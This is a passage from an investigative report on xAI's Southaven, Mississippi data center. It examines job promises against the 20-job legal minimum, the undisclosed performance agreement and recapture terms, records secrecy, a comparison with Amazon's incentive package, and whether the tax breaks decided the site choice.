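Reeves predicted hundreds of permanent jobs when he announced the project. State law requires xAI to create 20, and no binding commitment to a higher number is public.

### What officials promised

The Mississippi governor's office wrote that the project would create "hundreds of permanent jobs throughout DeSoto County". At the announcement, Reeves also predicted "thousands of indirect, subcontracting jobs", according to SuperTalk. Neither gave an exact number or a date by which xAI would fill the jobs. The phrase "throughout DeSoto County" is also vague enough to include workers at the power plant, which Lin described in January as part of the $20 billion project.

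The state has been more exact about at least one smaller project. Office of Governor Tate Reeves' *AVAIO Digital to locate $6 billion data center campus in Rankin County* (2025) gives a minimum of 60 direct jobs. But for the Compass campus in Meridian, Office of Governor Tate Reeves' *Compass Datacenters project generates $10 billion investment in Lauderdale County* (2025) promises "thousands of direct and indirect jobs". Nobody can check that total without knowing how many of the jobs are direct.

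xAI uses the same word as Reeves on the other side of the state line. xAI's *Why we chose Memphis* promises "hundreds of permanent jobs" in greater Memphis and across Tennessee. It is unclear whether the hundreds in DeSoto County are additional or whether some of the same jobs appear in both promises.

Two other figures have circulated in the press. Harress wrote in November that the six data centers should generate 100 jobs, citing Lin's report of 8 January. That report came out on the day of the announcement, months before anyone outside the company knew about Gun Range or Spam, so the figure can't be a forecast for all six buildings. No official appears to have confirmed it. It is a reasonable estimate for one building, judging by staffing elsewhere.

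Reeves's office wrote that the project would create "hundreds" of jobs, and both SuperTalk and the Associated Press reported "hundreds" from the event. Domain-b's *Musk’s xAI to Invest Record $20 Billion in Mississippi “MACROHARDRR” Data Center* reports that Reeves projected more than 1,000 permanent jobs, but the other accounts contradict that figure. He spoke of thousands only for indirect and subcontracting work.

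### What the law requires

To qualify for the data center exemption, a company must create at least 20 new full-time jobs with an average salary of at least 125% of the average state wage, according to the statute on FindLaw. Lin puts the state average at about $49,700:

- required average salary: $49,700 × 1.25 = $62,125
- smallest payroll that qualifies: 20 × $62,125 = about $1.24 million a year

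The salary rule applies to the average, so individual jobs can pay much less. For example, fifteen technicians earning $50,000 and five engineers earning $100,000 would average $62,500, which would meet the requirement. *Imported talent, local pollution*, published by Oligarch Watch, a newsletter critical of xAI, reported that the company advertised a starting rate of $20 an hour at a hiring event in October 2025. A full-time worker at that rate earns about $41,600 a year.

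The minimum also stays at 20 jobs however much a company invests. Corderill, a tenant on the Compass campus, won approval for the same state incentive with $100 million of equipment and at least 20 jobs, according to Trade and Industry Development's *MS* (2026). xAI is investing 200 times as much and has the same legal minimum.

The statute requires the $20 million minimum investment to be "in this state" but doesn't repeat that phrase for the jobs. The MDA presumably counts only jobs in Mississippi. But xAI has buildings less than half a mile apart on either side of the state line, and a technician could easily work in both. How the MDA would count that person is unclear.

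The performance agreement could require more than 20 jobs. MZX Tech's application should contain a proposed number. The Mississippi Development Authority recorded its approval of the agreement in the minutes but did not include a job number. If the agreement repeats the legal minimum, xAI could hire 20 people and keep the whole exemption.

The local property tax agreement probably doesn't set a job requirement. Lin reports that Madison County, which hosts Amazon, is the only county in Mississippi to tie the percentage of its fee to project benchmarks such as jobs.

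### How many people work there now

Neither xAI nor local officials appear to have published a headcount for Southaven, or a breakdown of permanent staff, contractors and construction workers. The available figures cover Memphis or the whole area.

The largest reported job count comes from xAI. The company wrote on its Memphis X account that it employs "almost 3,000 locally", according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI celebrates nearly 3,000 headcount at Memphis site*. In another post on that account, marking its third anniversary, xAI said it had created over 3,000 jobs and built three data centers, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI, creator of Grok and Grokipedia, celebrates its third birthday*. The third data center is presumably the one in Southaven, so the total probably includes people who work in Mississippi.

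It probably also includes many contractors, because earlier evidence points to a far smaller permanent staff:

- At the end of 2024, the xAI affiliate that manages Colossus reported 44 participants in its pension plan. xAI's California company had a separate plan with 724 participants, some of whom may have worked in Memphis.
- In June 2025, Brent Taylor, a Tennessee state senator who supports xAI, said it had about 300 employees and 1,100 contractors in Memphis. Oligarch Watch found no solid evidence for either number.
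- In January 2026, Oligarch Watch could identify 99 Memphis employees from LinkedIn profiles and other online sources.

The LinkedIn count of 99 employees is certainly too low, since many security guards and technicians have no profile there. But it is very unlikely that the company had close to 3,000 people on its own payroll at about the same time. If Taylor's proportions were roughly right and still held, nearly four in five of the 3,000 would be contractors.

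Official forecasts for Memphis also changed quickly. A report carried by Michigan Public (2024) cited the local utility's figure of 300 jobs but said it was unclear whether they were permanent. In December 2024 the local business chamber said the site was "ramping up to about 320 jobs", WREG reported. In *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis*, the Greater Memphis Chamber promises more than 500 in the initial phase.

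xAI was still recruiting in the autumn of 2026. The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI posts more than 100 jobs in Memphis area* reported openings in September at the Memphis and Southaven sites, in engineering, food service, power plant operations and legal work. The company has also moved in staff from elsewhere. According to EconoTimes' *Business Insider Reports SpaceX 20% Premium for Data Center Assignments* (2026), SpaceX offered employees 20% extra pay for six-week assignments in Memphis and Southaven. A count taken on site in those weeks would include people who already had jobs in other states.

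### Why a $20 billion building needs so few people

Most of the money spent on an AI data center goes to chips, which need little attention once they are running. Software assigns the work, monitors temperatures and flags faults. Workers replace failed parts, maintain the power and cooling systems, and guard the building. The engineers who develop Grok can use the chips from anywhere, and in September 2024 most of xAI's job listings were in California, according to Michigan Public.

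Oligarch Watch collected staffing figures for other data centers. The last column applies those that depend on floor area to MACROHARDRR's 800,000 square feet.

| Benchmark | Permanent staff | Equivalent for MACROHARDRR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | about 50 for the first building, including vendors | 50 |
| OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas | 100 in 1 million square feet | 80 |
| US Chamber of Commerce | 157 at a typical large data center | 157 |
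| Virginia's legislative audit commission | about 50 in 250,000 square feet | 160 |

The Abilene number is the city development agency's forecast for the finished site, while the Virginia commission's ratio describes a typical data center. Colossus-style buildings hold an unusual amount of equipment per square foot, so they may need more staff than the Virginia ratio implies. However, the Abilene site is also built for AI, and its forecast is for fewer staff than that ratio implies.

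On these figures, the building Reeves announced would employ between 50 and 160 people. "Hundreds" is more realistic for everything xAI now plans in Southaven. At the Virginia ratio, the 660,000 square feet at Gun Range would add 132 people, for a total of 292 in the two buildings, not counting Spam or the power plant. But officials promised "hundreds" for one data center and do not appear to have increased that number since.

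The Virginia commission also found that some distribution centers have one employee for every 650 square feet, compared with one for every 5,000 in a data center. MACROHARDRR was a logistics warehouse, and at the distribution-center ratio a company could employ about 1,230 people there, nearly eight times as many as a data center, though probably at lower pay.

### Investment per job

The next table divides the $20 billion by each job figure. The last column divides the $980 million in sales tax waived on $14 billion of equipment by the same job figures.

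| Permanent jobs | Basis | Investment per job | Sales tax waived per job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | legal minimum | $1 billion | $49 million |
| 100 | press figure | $200 million | $9.8 million |
| 160 | Virginia staffing ratio | $125 million | $6.1 million |
| 500 | a generous reading of "hundreds" | $40 million | $2.0 million |

AVAIO's project involves $100 million of investment per direct job, compared with $10 million for Amazon's first $10 billion in Madison County. xAI's $20 billion would create 200 jobs at AVAIO's ratio and 2,000 at Amazon's. Corderill's ratio is lower, at $5 million per job, but its investment covers only its own equipment because Compass provides the building.

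Even if xAI hired 500 people at the required average salary, their wages would total about $31 million a year, or $311 million over ten years, less than a third of the sales tax break on the first round of equipment. The state and local governments therefore need other returns, mainly the property tax fee, for the deal to pay off.

Each replacement of the chips increases the waived tax per permanent job, because it adds to the waived tax but requires few extra permanent staff, as the new servers would take the place of the old ones.

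### The thousands of indirect jobs

An indirect job is one at another business that supplies the project, such as an electrical contractor or a catering firm. Economists usually add a separate category, induced jobs, for those that workers support when they spend their wages in shops and restaurants. They estimate both with an input-output model, which tracks how much each industry in a region buys from the others:

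1. Estimate what the company will spend on wages and suppliers.
2. Remove the money that goes to businesses outside the region.
3. Follow the rest through local suppliers and households.
4. Convert that spending into jobs, using the typical revenue per worker in each industry.

The second step matters most for a data center. Suppose every $150,000 of local spending supports one job. If xAI spent $30 million a year with local businesses, that spending would support 200 indirect jobs. An analyst who wrongly counted $14 billion of chips and equipment as local spending would get more than 93,000 jobs, even though almost all of that money leaves Mississippi.

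The meaning of an estimate also depends on whether it counts jobs or years of work. According to US Chamber of Commerce figures cited by Oligarch Watch, building a typical large data center employs 1,688 local workers for 18 to 24 months, or about 2,500 to 3,400 years of work. A forecaster could describe that as "thousands of jobs" even if every job ended within two years.

No public study appears to support Reeves's figure. He also combined indirect jobs with subcontracting. A subcontractor who wires the data center is a construction worker, and economists normally count construction jobs separately from the long-term jobs an operating business supports.

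The forecast of "thousands" of jobs is believable for temporary work. xAI is building a power plant and fitting out three data centers in Southaven, and building one large data center can employ well over a thousand workers. The forecast is much less believable for permanent jobs. If the site had 160 permanent employees, 2,000 indirect jobs would be more than 12 per permanent employee.

xAI argues that its contractors have steadier work than that. Brent Mayo, its local project leader, told WREG that Musk wanted the company "in a constant state of build from now until eternity", and that up to 800 people from the Memphis area could be working at Colossus on any given day. The expansion in Southaven supports him so far. But this work lasts only as long as xAI keeps adding buildings or replacing equipment, and nothing public obliges it to do either.

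One large promise of spin-off jobs in Memphis has already failed. In December 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro would set up operations in the city, and its president, Ted Townsend, predicted thousands of high-tech jobs. The next month, Dell denied having any such plan. A year later, Oligarch Watch found no significant new operation by any of the three companies.

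### Local hiring and training

xAI appears to have made no binding public commitment to hire local people or train workers in Southaven. The state's definition of a qualifying business doesn't require the company to hire Mississippi residents. Many of the jobs could go to commuters from Memphis, just as Southaven residents can take jobs at Colossus. The training center in the land swap does not prepare anyone for work at xAI.

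The company says on its Memphis page that it prioritizes "long-term economic and educational partnerships" and works with local contractors. The page has a section on workforce development, but it doesn't mention a training program, a number of training places or a budget.

Mayo said in 2024 that xAI preferred to hire from Memphis and the surrounding region. Of the 99 employees whom Oligarch Watch identified, 43 had previously lived in greater Memphis or elsewhere in Tennessee, 53 had come from outside, and the origin of three was unknown. The true local share is probably higher than 43%, because engineers recruited from other technology companies are more likely to have a LinkedIn profile than guards hired nearby. If so, many of the local hires are in lower-paid jobs. Taylor said that xAI had taken people from food stamps to six-figure wages, but he could not name an example when a local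 news outlet asked for one.

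## Enforcement and public disclosure

xAI keeps its state tax exemption only if it meets the terms of its performance agreement with the MDA. If it falls short, the state can take back some or all of the tax it waived. But the agreement isn't public, so people outside the agency and the company can't tell what xAI promised or whether it is on track.

### What the agreement must contain

The Mississippi Code's *Certification of eligibility for tax exemption* (2019) sets only minimum terms for the agreement, which must list the company's obligations during the ten years of the exemption and let the state recover "all or a portion" of the waived taxes if the company doesn't meet them. The MDA and the company negotiate the rest, including how large a shortfall triggers recapture, how to calculate the amount, and whether the company gets time to catch up first.

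Those details could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose xAI promised 200 jobs, created 150, and had saved $980 million in sales tax on $14 billion of equipment. Any of these formulas would fit the words "all or a portion":

| Recapture formula | What xAI would repay |
| --- | --- |
| All the tax waived so far | $980 million |
| A share equal to the share of jobs missing (25%) | $245 million |
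| Only the tax waived in the year of the shortfall, if xAI bought $1 billion of equipment that year | $70 million |

Recapture matters more here than the threat of losing the exemption, because xAI saves the tax when it buys the chips. If the state ended the exemption in 2030 without recapture, xAI would keep the savings on everything it had already bought.

### Who checks

Lin reported that the MDA's program includes an annual review, and that a company can lose its exemption and face further penalties if an audit finds it isn't meeting the requirements. Section 57-113-25 of the code, which covers the agreement, doesn't mention a review or an audit. They probably come from the agency's rules, the contract or another part of the law.

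The MDA told Lin that it runs the exemption as a "performance contract", with the legislature and the state Auditor as further checks. It said the system would work "even when no one is watching closely". Whether it does depends heavily on the MDA, which recruited xAI, negotiated the contract and would have to decide whether to declare a breach. The Auditor, an elected official outside the agency, is more independent, but no audit of xAI's exemption appears to be public.

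Mississippi has published more detailed procedures for another incentive, the Flexible Tax Incentive, which gives companies tax credits. Under the state's administrative code (*6 Miss. Code. R. 9-3.7*, 2018), a company that fails to file its annual report can lose some or all of its credits. If it has already used them, the Department of Revenue collects the money as a tax debt. xAI's contract may well have a similar clause, since the same department administers the data center exemption.

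### If xAI creates too few jobs

The legal minimum is 20 jobs, which a data center of this size should easily exceed, so a shortfall is likely only if the performance agreement sets a higher number. The deadline in xAI's certification isn't public either, so even an exact count of xAI's staff in Southaven wouldn't show whether the company was late.

If xAI missed a deadline, the Mississippi Development Authority might choose to extend it. The agency did this for East Systems, a company in Columbus, Mississippi, with a $98,900 building grant. East Systems had until 8 December 2024 to create the required jobs. In October 2025, more than ten months after that deadline, the agency approved a new version of the contract that extended it to 8 December 2025.

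Extending a deadline can make sense for a state that would rather have late jobs than a refund. The public could see that East Systems got an extension because the minutes give both the old date and the new one. The minutes on xAI's agreement give no deadline, although the tax at stake on its first $14 billion of equipment is roughly 10,000 times the size of East Systems' grant.

The MDA has less discretion to relax the 20-job requirement, since it is a condition of the program as well as a term of the contract. It is less clear what happens if xAI reaches 20 jobs and later drops below that number. The agreement must cover all ten years, so a well-drafted one would require xAI to keep the jobs as well as create them.

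### If xAI breaks environmental law

A company can claim the exemption only while it complies with "all state and local tax laws, and related ordinances and resolutions". "Related" most naturally means related to tax. On that reading, xAI could lose the exemption while it had an unpaid property tax bill, but not for breaching an air permit or a city noise ordinance.

MZX Tech, which signed the performance agreement, also faces the penalties for stormwater violations that Mississippi Today reported. Nothing in section 57-113-25 puts the company's tax exemption at risk because of those violations.

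The lawsuit over the turbines probably doesn't threaten the exemption either. The federal court found that the NAACP has standing to sue under the Clean Air Act (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*). But the NAACP is not a party to the performance agreement, so even if it won, it would have trouble forcing the state to recapture any tax.

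The MDA could have made xAI's tax breaks conditional on following environmental law. That would give xAI far more reason to comply than MDEQ's fines do, because losing even a tenth of the tax waived on $14 billion of equipment would cost it $98 million. The agreement may contain such a condition, but neither the MDA nor xAI appears to have said so.

The MDA can also add conditions to the exemption by rule "from time to time." It could require environmental compliance from every certified data center this way. xAI might object that a new rule can't change a contract it has already signed, but the state would have a reasonable argument because the statute applies these later conditions to the exemptions themselves.

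### If the owner or the use changes

SpaceX bought xAI less than five weeks after the MDA approved the performance agreement. The agency must give prior approval before "any other person or business or tax account" may use the exemption. The purchase probably didn't break that rule, because MZX Tech held the exemption beforehand and is still a subsidiary of xAI. Only xAI's ownership changed. The statute doesn't treat a change of parent company as a transfer, but some contracts do, and the performance agreement might.

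The words "tax account" may matter more in practice because the group uses different companies for different tasks. For example, X.AI, LLC agreed to buy the power plant's bonds, while MZX Tech was to borrow the money. If X.AI or SpaceX ordered chips for Southaven on its own tax account, it would need the MDA's approval to buy them without paying sales tax, even though the chips would go into the same racks.

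The Mississippi Development Authority's agenda for 24 February 2026, three weeks after the merger, lists no such approval for MZX Tech. The agency may have considered it at another meeting or decided it wasn't necessary.

Renting out computing power raises a different problem. xAI already does this in Memphis, where Anthropic has access to Colossus 1 and its more than 220,000 chips, according to an xAI press release quoted in the blog post *SpaceX to File for IPO*. That data center is in Tennessee, so Mississippi's exemption has nothing to do with it. A similar contract in Southaven would have different effects depending on who owned the chips:

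- If xAI owned and ran them and the customer paid for computing time, the exemption would probably continue. The customer would be buying a service, and xAI would still be using the equipment.
- If the customer bought its own chips and put them in xAI's building, it would probably need its own certification. Corderill got one as a tenant on the Compass campus in Meridian.
- If xAI sold its chips to a finance company and leased them back, the finance company would become the owner. Whether that counts as a transfer could depend on the contract.

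The state also has to know where the servers are, because the tax exemption is for equipment at certified facilities in Mississippi. A truck could take servers from Southaven to xAI's Memphis buildings in minutes. An auditor who checked only invoices would not notice if servers bought tax-free for Southaven ended up in Tennessee.

### Which documents are public

The public can see that Mississippi approved the agreements but not what is in them.

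| Document | Public? | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MDA agendas and minutes | yes | the parties, the statute and the date of approval |
| MZX Tech's application | no copy published | proposed jobs, a schedule and a two-year business plan |
| State certification | no copy published | the deadline for xAI's commitments |
| Performance agreement | no copy published | xAI's obligations and the recapture terms |
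| Fee-in-lieu agreement | no copy published | the size and length of the property tax discount |
| Forecast of property tax payments | none published | – |
| July 2026 order on the turbines | yes | a retirement date for each of the 69 turbines |

The secrecy around the tax agreements doesn't extend to all of Mississippi's dealings with xAI. Anyone can read the agreement in the last row, between the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality and MZX Tech, and check whether the company has met each deadline. The NAACP also got the emails behind the turbine decision through public records requests.

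Harress wrote in November 2026 that details of the state's data center deals "remain hidden from the public". He linked the phrase to a 6 March report by The Commercial Appeal, a Memphis newspaper, on the Southaven project, and the terms missing then were still undisclosed in November.

Lawmakers have had at least one chance to ask about the tax agreements. On 13 July, a state task force on AI heard from elected officials and power companies about data centers (Smith, 2026, *Data centers take center stage at Mississippi State Capitol*). Cork also spoke to the task force that summer about how Amazon's incentives differ from the standard program. Lin's account of the task force's meetings includes no new disclosure about xAI's contract. Nobody appears to have sued to get the tax agreements.

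The best place to look for the fee-in-lieu agreement may be the minutes of the DeSoto County supervisors and the Southaven aldermen. Mississippi courts have long held that a local board can bind itself only through its minutes, which must include enough of a contract to show what each side owes. If the county and city followed that rule, the fee percentage may be in their records, even though neither has publicized it.

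### The law on keeping records secret

The MDA has strong legal grounds for refusing a records request. Under section 57-1-14 of the state code, as it stood in January 2025, records with "client information" about development projects were exempt from the public records law for two years after the agency received the information (FindLaw, 2025).

In 2025 the legislature passed a bill to make the confidentiality period four years. The bill reached its final form on 10 March, according to LegiPlex's *Mississippi House Bill HB917* (2025). It very likely became law, since the Mississippi House of Representatives' *Summary of Major Legislation* (2025) includes it. LegiPlex reported that supporters argued secrecy helps the state attract companies, while critics thought four years was too long.

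MZX Tech must have applied before the MDA approved its agreement on 30 December 2025. For whatever it had submitted by then, the two limits work out like this:

- two years: open by the end of 2027
- four years: open by the end of 2029, after four of the ten exempt years

Each new document has its own confidentiality period, so the public could always be checking xAI's performance about four years late. If xAI files a report on its 2030 jobs in early 2031, the agency could withhold it until early 2035, when the exemption will have less than a year left.

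The bill may also protect local records. The House-passed version of the Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 917* (2025) replaced "Mississippi Development Authority" with "a public body", which would cover counties and cities. LegiPlex's summary still describes the exemption as applying to the agency's records, so it is unclear which wording is in the final bill. If it is the House's wording, DeSoto County and Southaven could also cite the four-year rule.

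A requester could also point to a second, much shorter limit in the January 2025 text, which protects "confidential client information" while the MDA is negotiating and for 30 days after it approves a project. Under that limit, the information would have become subject to disclosure at the end of January 2026. This reading oddly gives confidential information less protection than ordinary client information, and a court would have to decide how the two rules fit together.

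A requester could also argue that xAI's job target and the recapture formula are terms the state agreed to, not information about a client. The agency could black out xAI's business plans and release the rest.

Some details might stay secret even after four years. The Mississippi Code's *Commercial and financial information exempt from provisions of public access* (2018) exempts proprietary business information that companies must submit to public bodies, with no time limit. The exemption could reasonably cover what xAI pays for each chip, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of people xAI promised to hire.

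xAI's deal in Atlanta was more open. There the company and X, Musk's social network, sought a tax break for computing equipment from Develop Fulton, the county's development agency. The agreement and its estimated value came out through a records request, Fortune (2025) reported. The agency's executive director, Sarah-Elizabeth Langford, said it had asked the companies to take part in forums, provide mentoring every quarter and sponsor AI events. Those are modest obligations, but residents know what they are and can ask whether the companies have met them.

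### Amazon's package

Amazon's 2024 deal shows what Mississippi asks for and what it publishes when lawmakers write incentives for one company. Cork told the AI task force that the package was "different by design".

The Mississippi Legislature's *Senate Bill 2001* (2024) sets conditions that no data center developer in the state except Amazon has met so far, though it doesn't name the company. A developer must commit to investing at least $10 billion and creating at least 1,000 new full-time jobs that pay, on average, at least 125% of the state average. It had to start construction after 1 January 2024 and must have at least one data center running by the end of 2027. Later expansions require another $500 million and 50 jobs.

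Contractors count toward the 1,000-job requirement, as do people at other businesses that maintain equipment or supply services to the project. Amazon could meet the requirement with far fewer than 1,000 employees of its own.

In return, Amazon gets much more than xAI does. Besides the permanent sales tax exemption on equipment, the law exempts electricity and fuel from sales tax and gives the project an income tax exemption. It speeds up some utility approvals and lets public agencies negotiate certain construction contracts without the usual bidding. The state also provides the $44 million in appropriations and the $215 million loan to Madison County. In October 2025 the MDA approved a further $5 million for infrastructure in Vicksburg under its agreement with Amazon.

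| | Amazon | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum investment in state law | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Minimum jobs in state law | 1,000, including contractors | 20 |
| State appropriations | $44 million | none announced |
| State loan for local infrastructure | $215 million | none announced |
| Sales tax exemption on equipment | permanent | ten years |
| Property tax fee tied to jobs | yes, 700 by 2036 | not disclosed |
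| Estimated property tax payments | published | not published |
| State economist's forecast | published | none published |

xAI's terms are less generous mainly because they end. Once its ten years are up, xAI will normally owe sales tax on new equipment, while Amazon will still owe nothing. xAI has also received no announced state grant or loan for the project, so Mississippi has less of its own money at risk if the company leaves.

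Amazon's minimum investment is 500 times xAI's, and its minimum number of jobs is 50 times xAI's. xAI's actual investment is large, but the law would let it keep the exemption after spending only the minimum, unless its contract requires more.

xAI's recapture terms may be stricter than Amazon's. The law behind xAI's exemption requires a way to recover waived taxes. The 2024 act instead requires Amazon to repay all or part of the "funds provided by the state" if it misses its minimums, plus any penalties or damages the state demands. That phrase clearly covers grants, but it may not cover taxes Amazon never paid. The state does have other leverage, because the MDA told Lin that Amazon must perform each year to "unlock" the next year's benefits.

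Madison County added its own conditions, which require Amazon to create 700 jobs by 2036, keep them for five years, and invest $10 billion by 2030. If Amazon misses these targets, it pays a higher property tax fee. Raising the fee is simpler than recapture because the county doesn't have to recover money the company has already saved.

Madison is also the only county in the state to publish its estimated payments, according to Lin. Amazon should pay about $28 million in 2027 and more than $1 billion over the first ten years, shared among the county, schools, city and community college. Since that averages more than $100 million a year, most of the money depends on buildings Amazon has yet to open. Residents can compare the first payment with the estimate next year.

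People in Southaven have no such figure. DeSoto County could publish its own estimate as a total, like Madison's figures, without revealing what xAI pays for chips.

The state economist's forecast for Amazon is less favorable to the deal than the county's, at $195 million in state revenue over the construction phase and the first 15 years of operation. If 70% of Amazon's first $10 billion goes to equipment, the sales tax on that equipment alone would be $490 million. The two figures measure different things, because the state would have collected neither if Amazon had gone elsewhere. But lawmakers and voters can at least debate these figures, while they have no such figures for xAI.

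## The officials' case and its critics

Reeves, Cork and Musselwhite have given several reasons why the deal is worth its tax breaks. In January 2026 they spoke mostly about revenue and the size of the investment. As opposition grew, they talked more about competition between states and, by November, national security.

### New tax revenue

At the announcement, Reeves said tax revenue from the project would support infrastructure, health and human services, educators, firefighters, police and parks, SuperTalk reported. The list includes both state and local services, but most of the direct revenue is local. The county, city and schools share the property tax fee, while the state must benefit indirectly because of the data center exemption, for example through income tax on workers' wages.

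On 6 January, two days before the announcement, Musselwhite projected that xAI would bring DeSoto County $60 million a year by 2028, with $20 million of it going to Southaven's general fund, according to DeSoto County News' *Residents present petition against xAI to Southaven aldermen*. He said the city needed the money to hire police, improve parks and fix infrastructure without federal grants.

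The county has published no forecast to compare with his, but the tax rates allow a check. Southaven's rate is almost exactly a third of the combined property tax rate, and $20 million is a third of $60 million, so he was probably describing property tax payments. To produce $60 million a year, xAI's property would need to have this appraised value:

| Fee, as a share of the normal tax | Appraised value needed |
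| --- | --- |
| One-third (the legal minimum) | $9.9 billion |
| One-half | $6.6 billion |
| Full tax | $3.3 billion |

The $20 billion investment could be appraised at far less than $9.9 billion. In Memphis, xAI's expected tax in 2025 was based on $2.2 billion of its reported $12 billion investment, according to Hardiman. At the same ratio, $20 billion in Southaven would be appraised at about $3.7 billion, for a minimum fee of about $22 million a year. The mayor's forecast therefore looks high for one building at the minimum fee. It is more plausible if the city and county negotiated a higher percentage, or if xAI fills its two newer data centers in Southaven.

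No xAI payment under the Southaven fee agreements appears to be public yet. The city has received some benefits outside the tax system, including the $40 million in the land swap. At the 6 January meeting, the aldermen also approved $3.46 million of State Line Road improvements, which an xAI subsidiary is paying for.

Memphis is better evidence that a data center can bring in substantial tax revenue. The city expects $589 million in property taxes in the 2027 fiscal year, up from $574 million, and Mayor Paul Young said xAI contributed roughly $26 million, according to the Tri-State Defender. That is about 4% of the total. Art Davis, the city's chief financial officer, told the council that the improved finances weren't a trend yet, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceX tax revenue helps keep Memphis ahead of budget*. But Memphis gave xAI no property tax discount, so its revenue doesn't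 show how much Southaven will collect with one.

Local governments around Atlanta appear to give up much less than Mississippi allows. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) describes a typical three-building complex worth more than $2 billion, with a normal property tax bill of $33.6 million. Local governments would waive $5.9 million of that, or 18%. A local government that charges Mississippi's minimum fee waives 67%. The Georgia example comes from only a few projects, but it suggests that a county can attract data centers without offering the largest discount allowed.

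The accounting firm PwC estimated that data centers in Mississippi directly contributed $141 million in state and local taxes in 2024, up 29% in a year, according to Lin. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, commissioned the study. Dan Diorio, the coalition's vice president of state policy, argues that the wider business activity around data centers far outweighs the cost of the exemptions.

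The $141 million shows that data centers pay tax even in a state with generous exemptions. But that total doesn't account for the taxes waived, and it predates xAI's purchases in Southaven. It also can't show how much of the revenue Mississippi would have received without the incentives.

### "Already on the books"

Cork said in January that xAI was using incentives "already on the books" (Corder and Tyson, 2026, *xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven data center*). That answers the charge of favoritism, but it doesn't show that those incentives suit a $20 billion project.

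Mississippi's minimum requirements are low for the region. The table uses a comparison from *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), the full University of Georgia study behind the state auditors' summary.

| State | Minimum investment | Minimum jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mississippi | $20 million | 20 |
| South Carolina | $50 million | 25 |
| North Carolina | $75 million is common | varies, sometimes none |
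| Tennessee | about $100 million | varies |
| Georgia, in counties of more than 50,000 people | $250 million | 25 |
| Florida | none in dollars, but at least 100 megawatts of computing load | generally none |

xAI's project is large enough to meet any of these investment thresholds. The bigger weakness is that Mississippi's 20-job minimum doesn't rise with the tax a company saves.

The standard program also allows negotiation. The MDA could have asked for more jobs in the performance agreement, and the city and county could have set the fee above one-third. If "nothing special" means that xAI had to meet only the statutory minimums, officials may have missed a chance to get more from an unusually large investor.

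In February, Cork said people should look at what each data center is doing and "scrutinize them on a one-off basis", according to Our Tupelo. That is sensible, but residents can't scrutinize xAI's tax breaks without seeing the terms of its agreements.

He has also said that Mississippi is moving from paying incentives up front toward tax credits based on measures such as investment, News From The States reported. xAI's exemption only partly fits that description, because the company saves the sales tax before anyone can count the permanent jobs the project creates.

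Two research and advocacy groups object to the program as a whole. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First says the program waives most of the tax a data center would owe, because equipment is the largest cost. The Center for Economic Accountability gave Mississippi its award for the worst economic development deal of 2025, citing the "breadth and length" of the tax breaks.

The award was for the Compass data center campus in Meridian, not for xAI. Compass uses the same state exemption, so the criticism of its breadth applies in Southaven too, but the local property tax contracts are separate and could be quite different. Officials in Meridian see the Compass deal very differently. Mayor Percy Bland told the state's AI task force that he expected the city's budget to double over the next eight to ten years, Lin reported. Lauderdale County, where Meridian is, also expects significant revenue from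 the Compass fee. These expectations don't contradict the award, since a deal can bring a small city a lot of money and still waive more tax than necessary.

### Whether xAI would have gone elsewhere

The MDA argues that tax incentives take no money from existing services. It told Lin that they represent revenue "the state would not have collected if the company had located elsewhere". This is logically correct, but the waived tax costs the state nothing only if xAI would have gone elsewhere without the incentives.

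A rough calculation shows how confident officials would need to be. Take $1 billion of equipment that xAI uses for five years, with the minimum property tax fee and the same loss of value as in the earlier example:

- If the tax breaks brought xAI to Mississippi, the public gains $18.2 million in fees.
- If xAI would have come anyway, the public loses $70 million in sales tax and $36.4 million in property tax, a total of $106.4 million.

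The expected gain and loss balance when the chance that the tax breaks were decisive is:

$106.4 million ÷ ($106.4 million + $18.2 million) = about 85%

With a 50% fee, the break-even chance would be about 78%. Taxes on wages and local suppliers would lower it further, while public costs such as road repairs and pollution would raise it. The calculation treats the state and local governments as a single government, although the state gives up the sales tax and the local governments collect the fee.

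Much of what is known about xAI's decision suggests the chance was lower than that. The company had apparently bought both of its Southaven sites before the MDA approved the tax agreements, though it may already have been counting on the exemption.

Southaven's location is stronger evidence. Musselwhite wrote in August 2025 that after xAI bought its second Memphis site, just north of the state line, Southaven's industrial land "became ideal for further expansion", according to The Daily Memphian. At the January announcement, xAI's chief financial officer, Anthony Armstrong, emphasized the area's "coherent compute density", meaning that a very large number of chips sit close enough together to work as a single machine. xAI could not have gotten that by taking a tax break in Ohio or Texas.

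Reeves, too, put the tax breaks second, telling reporters that "the major incentive" behind xAI's decision was that Mississippi was "open for business". He may have been speaking loosely at a celebration, but the remark is awkward for a state that defends a large tax exemption as essential.

xAI's first Memphis data center is the closest thing to a test case. The company neither sought nor received tax incentives there, according to ProPublica. The Greater Memphis Chamber, which helped to recruit xAI, also said that it took no incentives from the state and chose the city for the speed at which it could do business.

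A good counterargument is that xAI needed to be near Memphis but not necessarily in Mississippi. It could have looked for another building a mile or two north in Tennessee, which has its own sales tax exemption for data centers. If Mississippi had charged sales tax while Tennessee charged none, the $980 million in tax on $14 billion of equipment would have been enough to influence a choice between two similar warehouses. A sales tax exemption may therefore matter more for a project at the border than for one in the middle of the state.

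The MDA's argument depends on xAI having a suitable alternative in Tennessee. xAI already owned the old power plant in Southaven, which gave a nearby building an advantage that few Tennessee warehouses could match. The tax breaks may have improved Mississippi's chances, but the argument requires near-certainty that they decided the location, and the evidence doesn't support that.

### What Georgia's auditors found

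Georgia has studied this question in more detail than Mississippi has. Its auditors commissioned the University of Georgia to estimate how much of the state's data center activity resulted from its sales tax exemption. Justice and Shepherd concluded that 30% did and that the other 70% would have happened anyway.

The researchers used a fixed effects regression, which compares places over time while allowing for lasting differences between them, such as geography, that could distort the result. They combined a national database of data centers with figures on electricity prices, available workers and wages. They measured activity by employment, which they estimated from each center's floor area.

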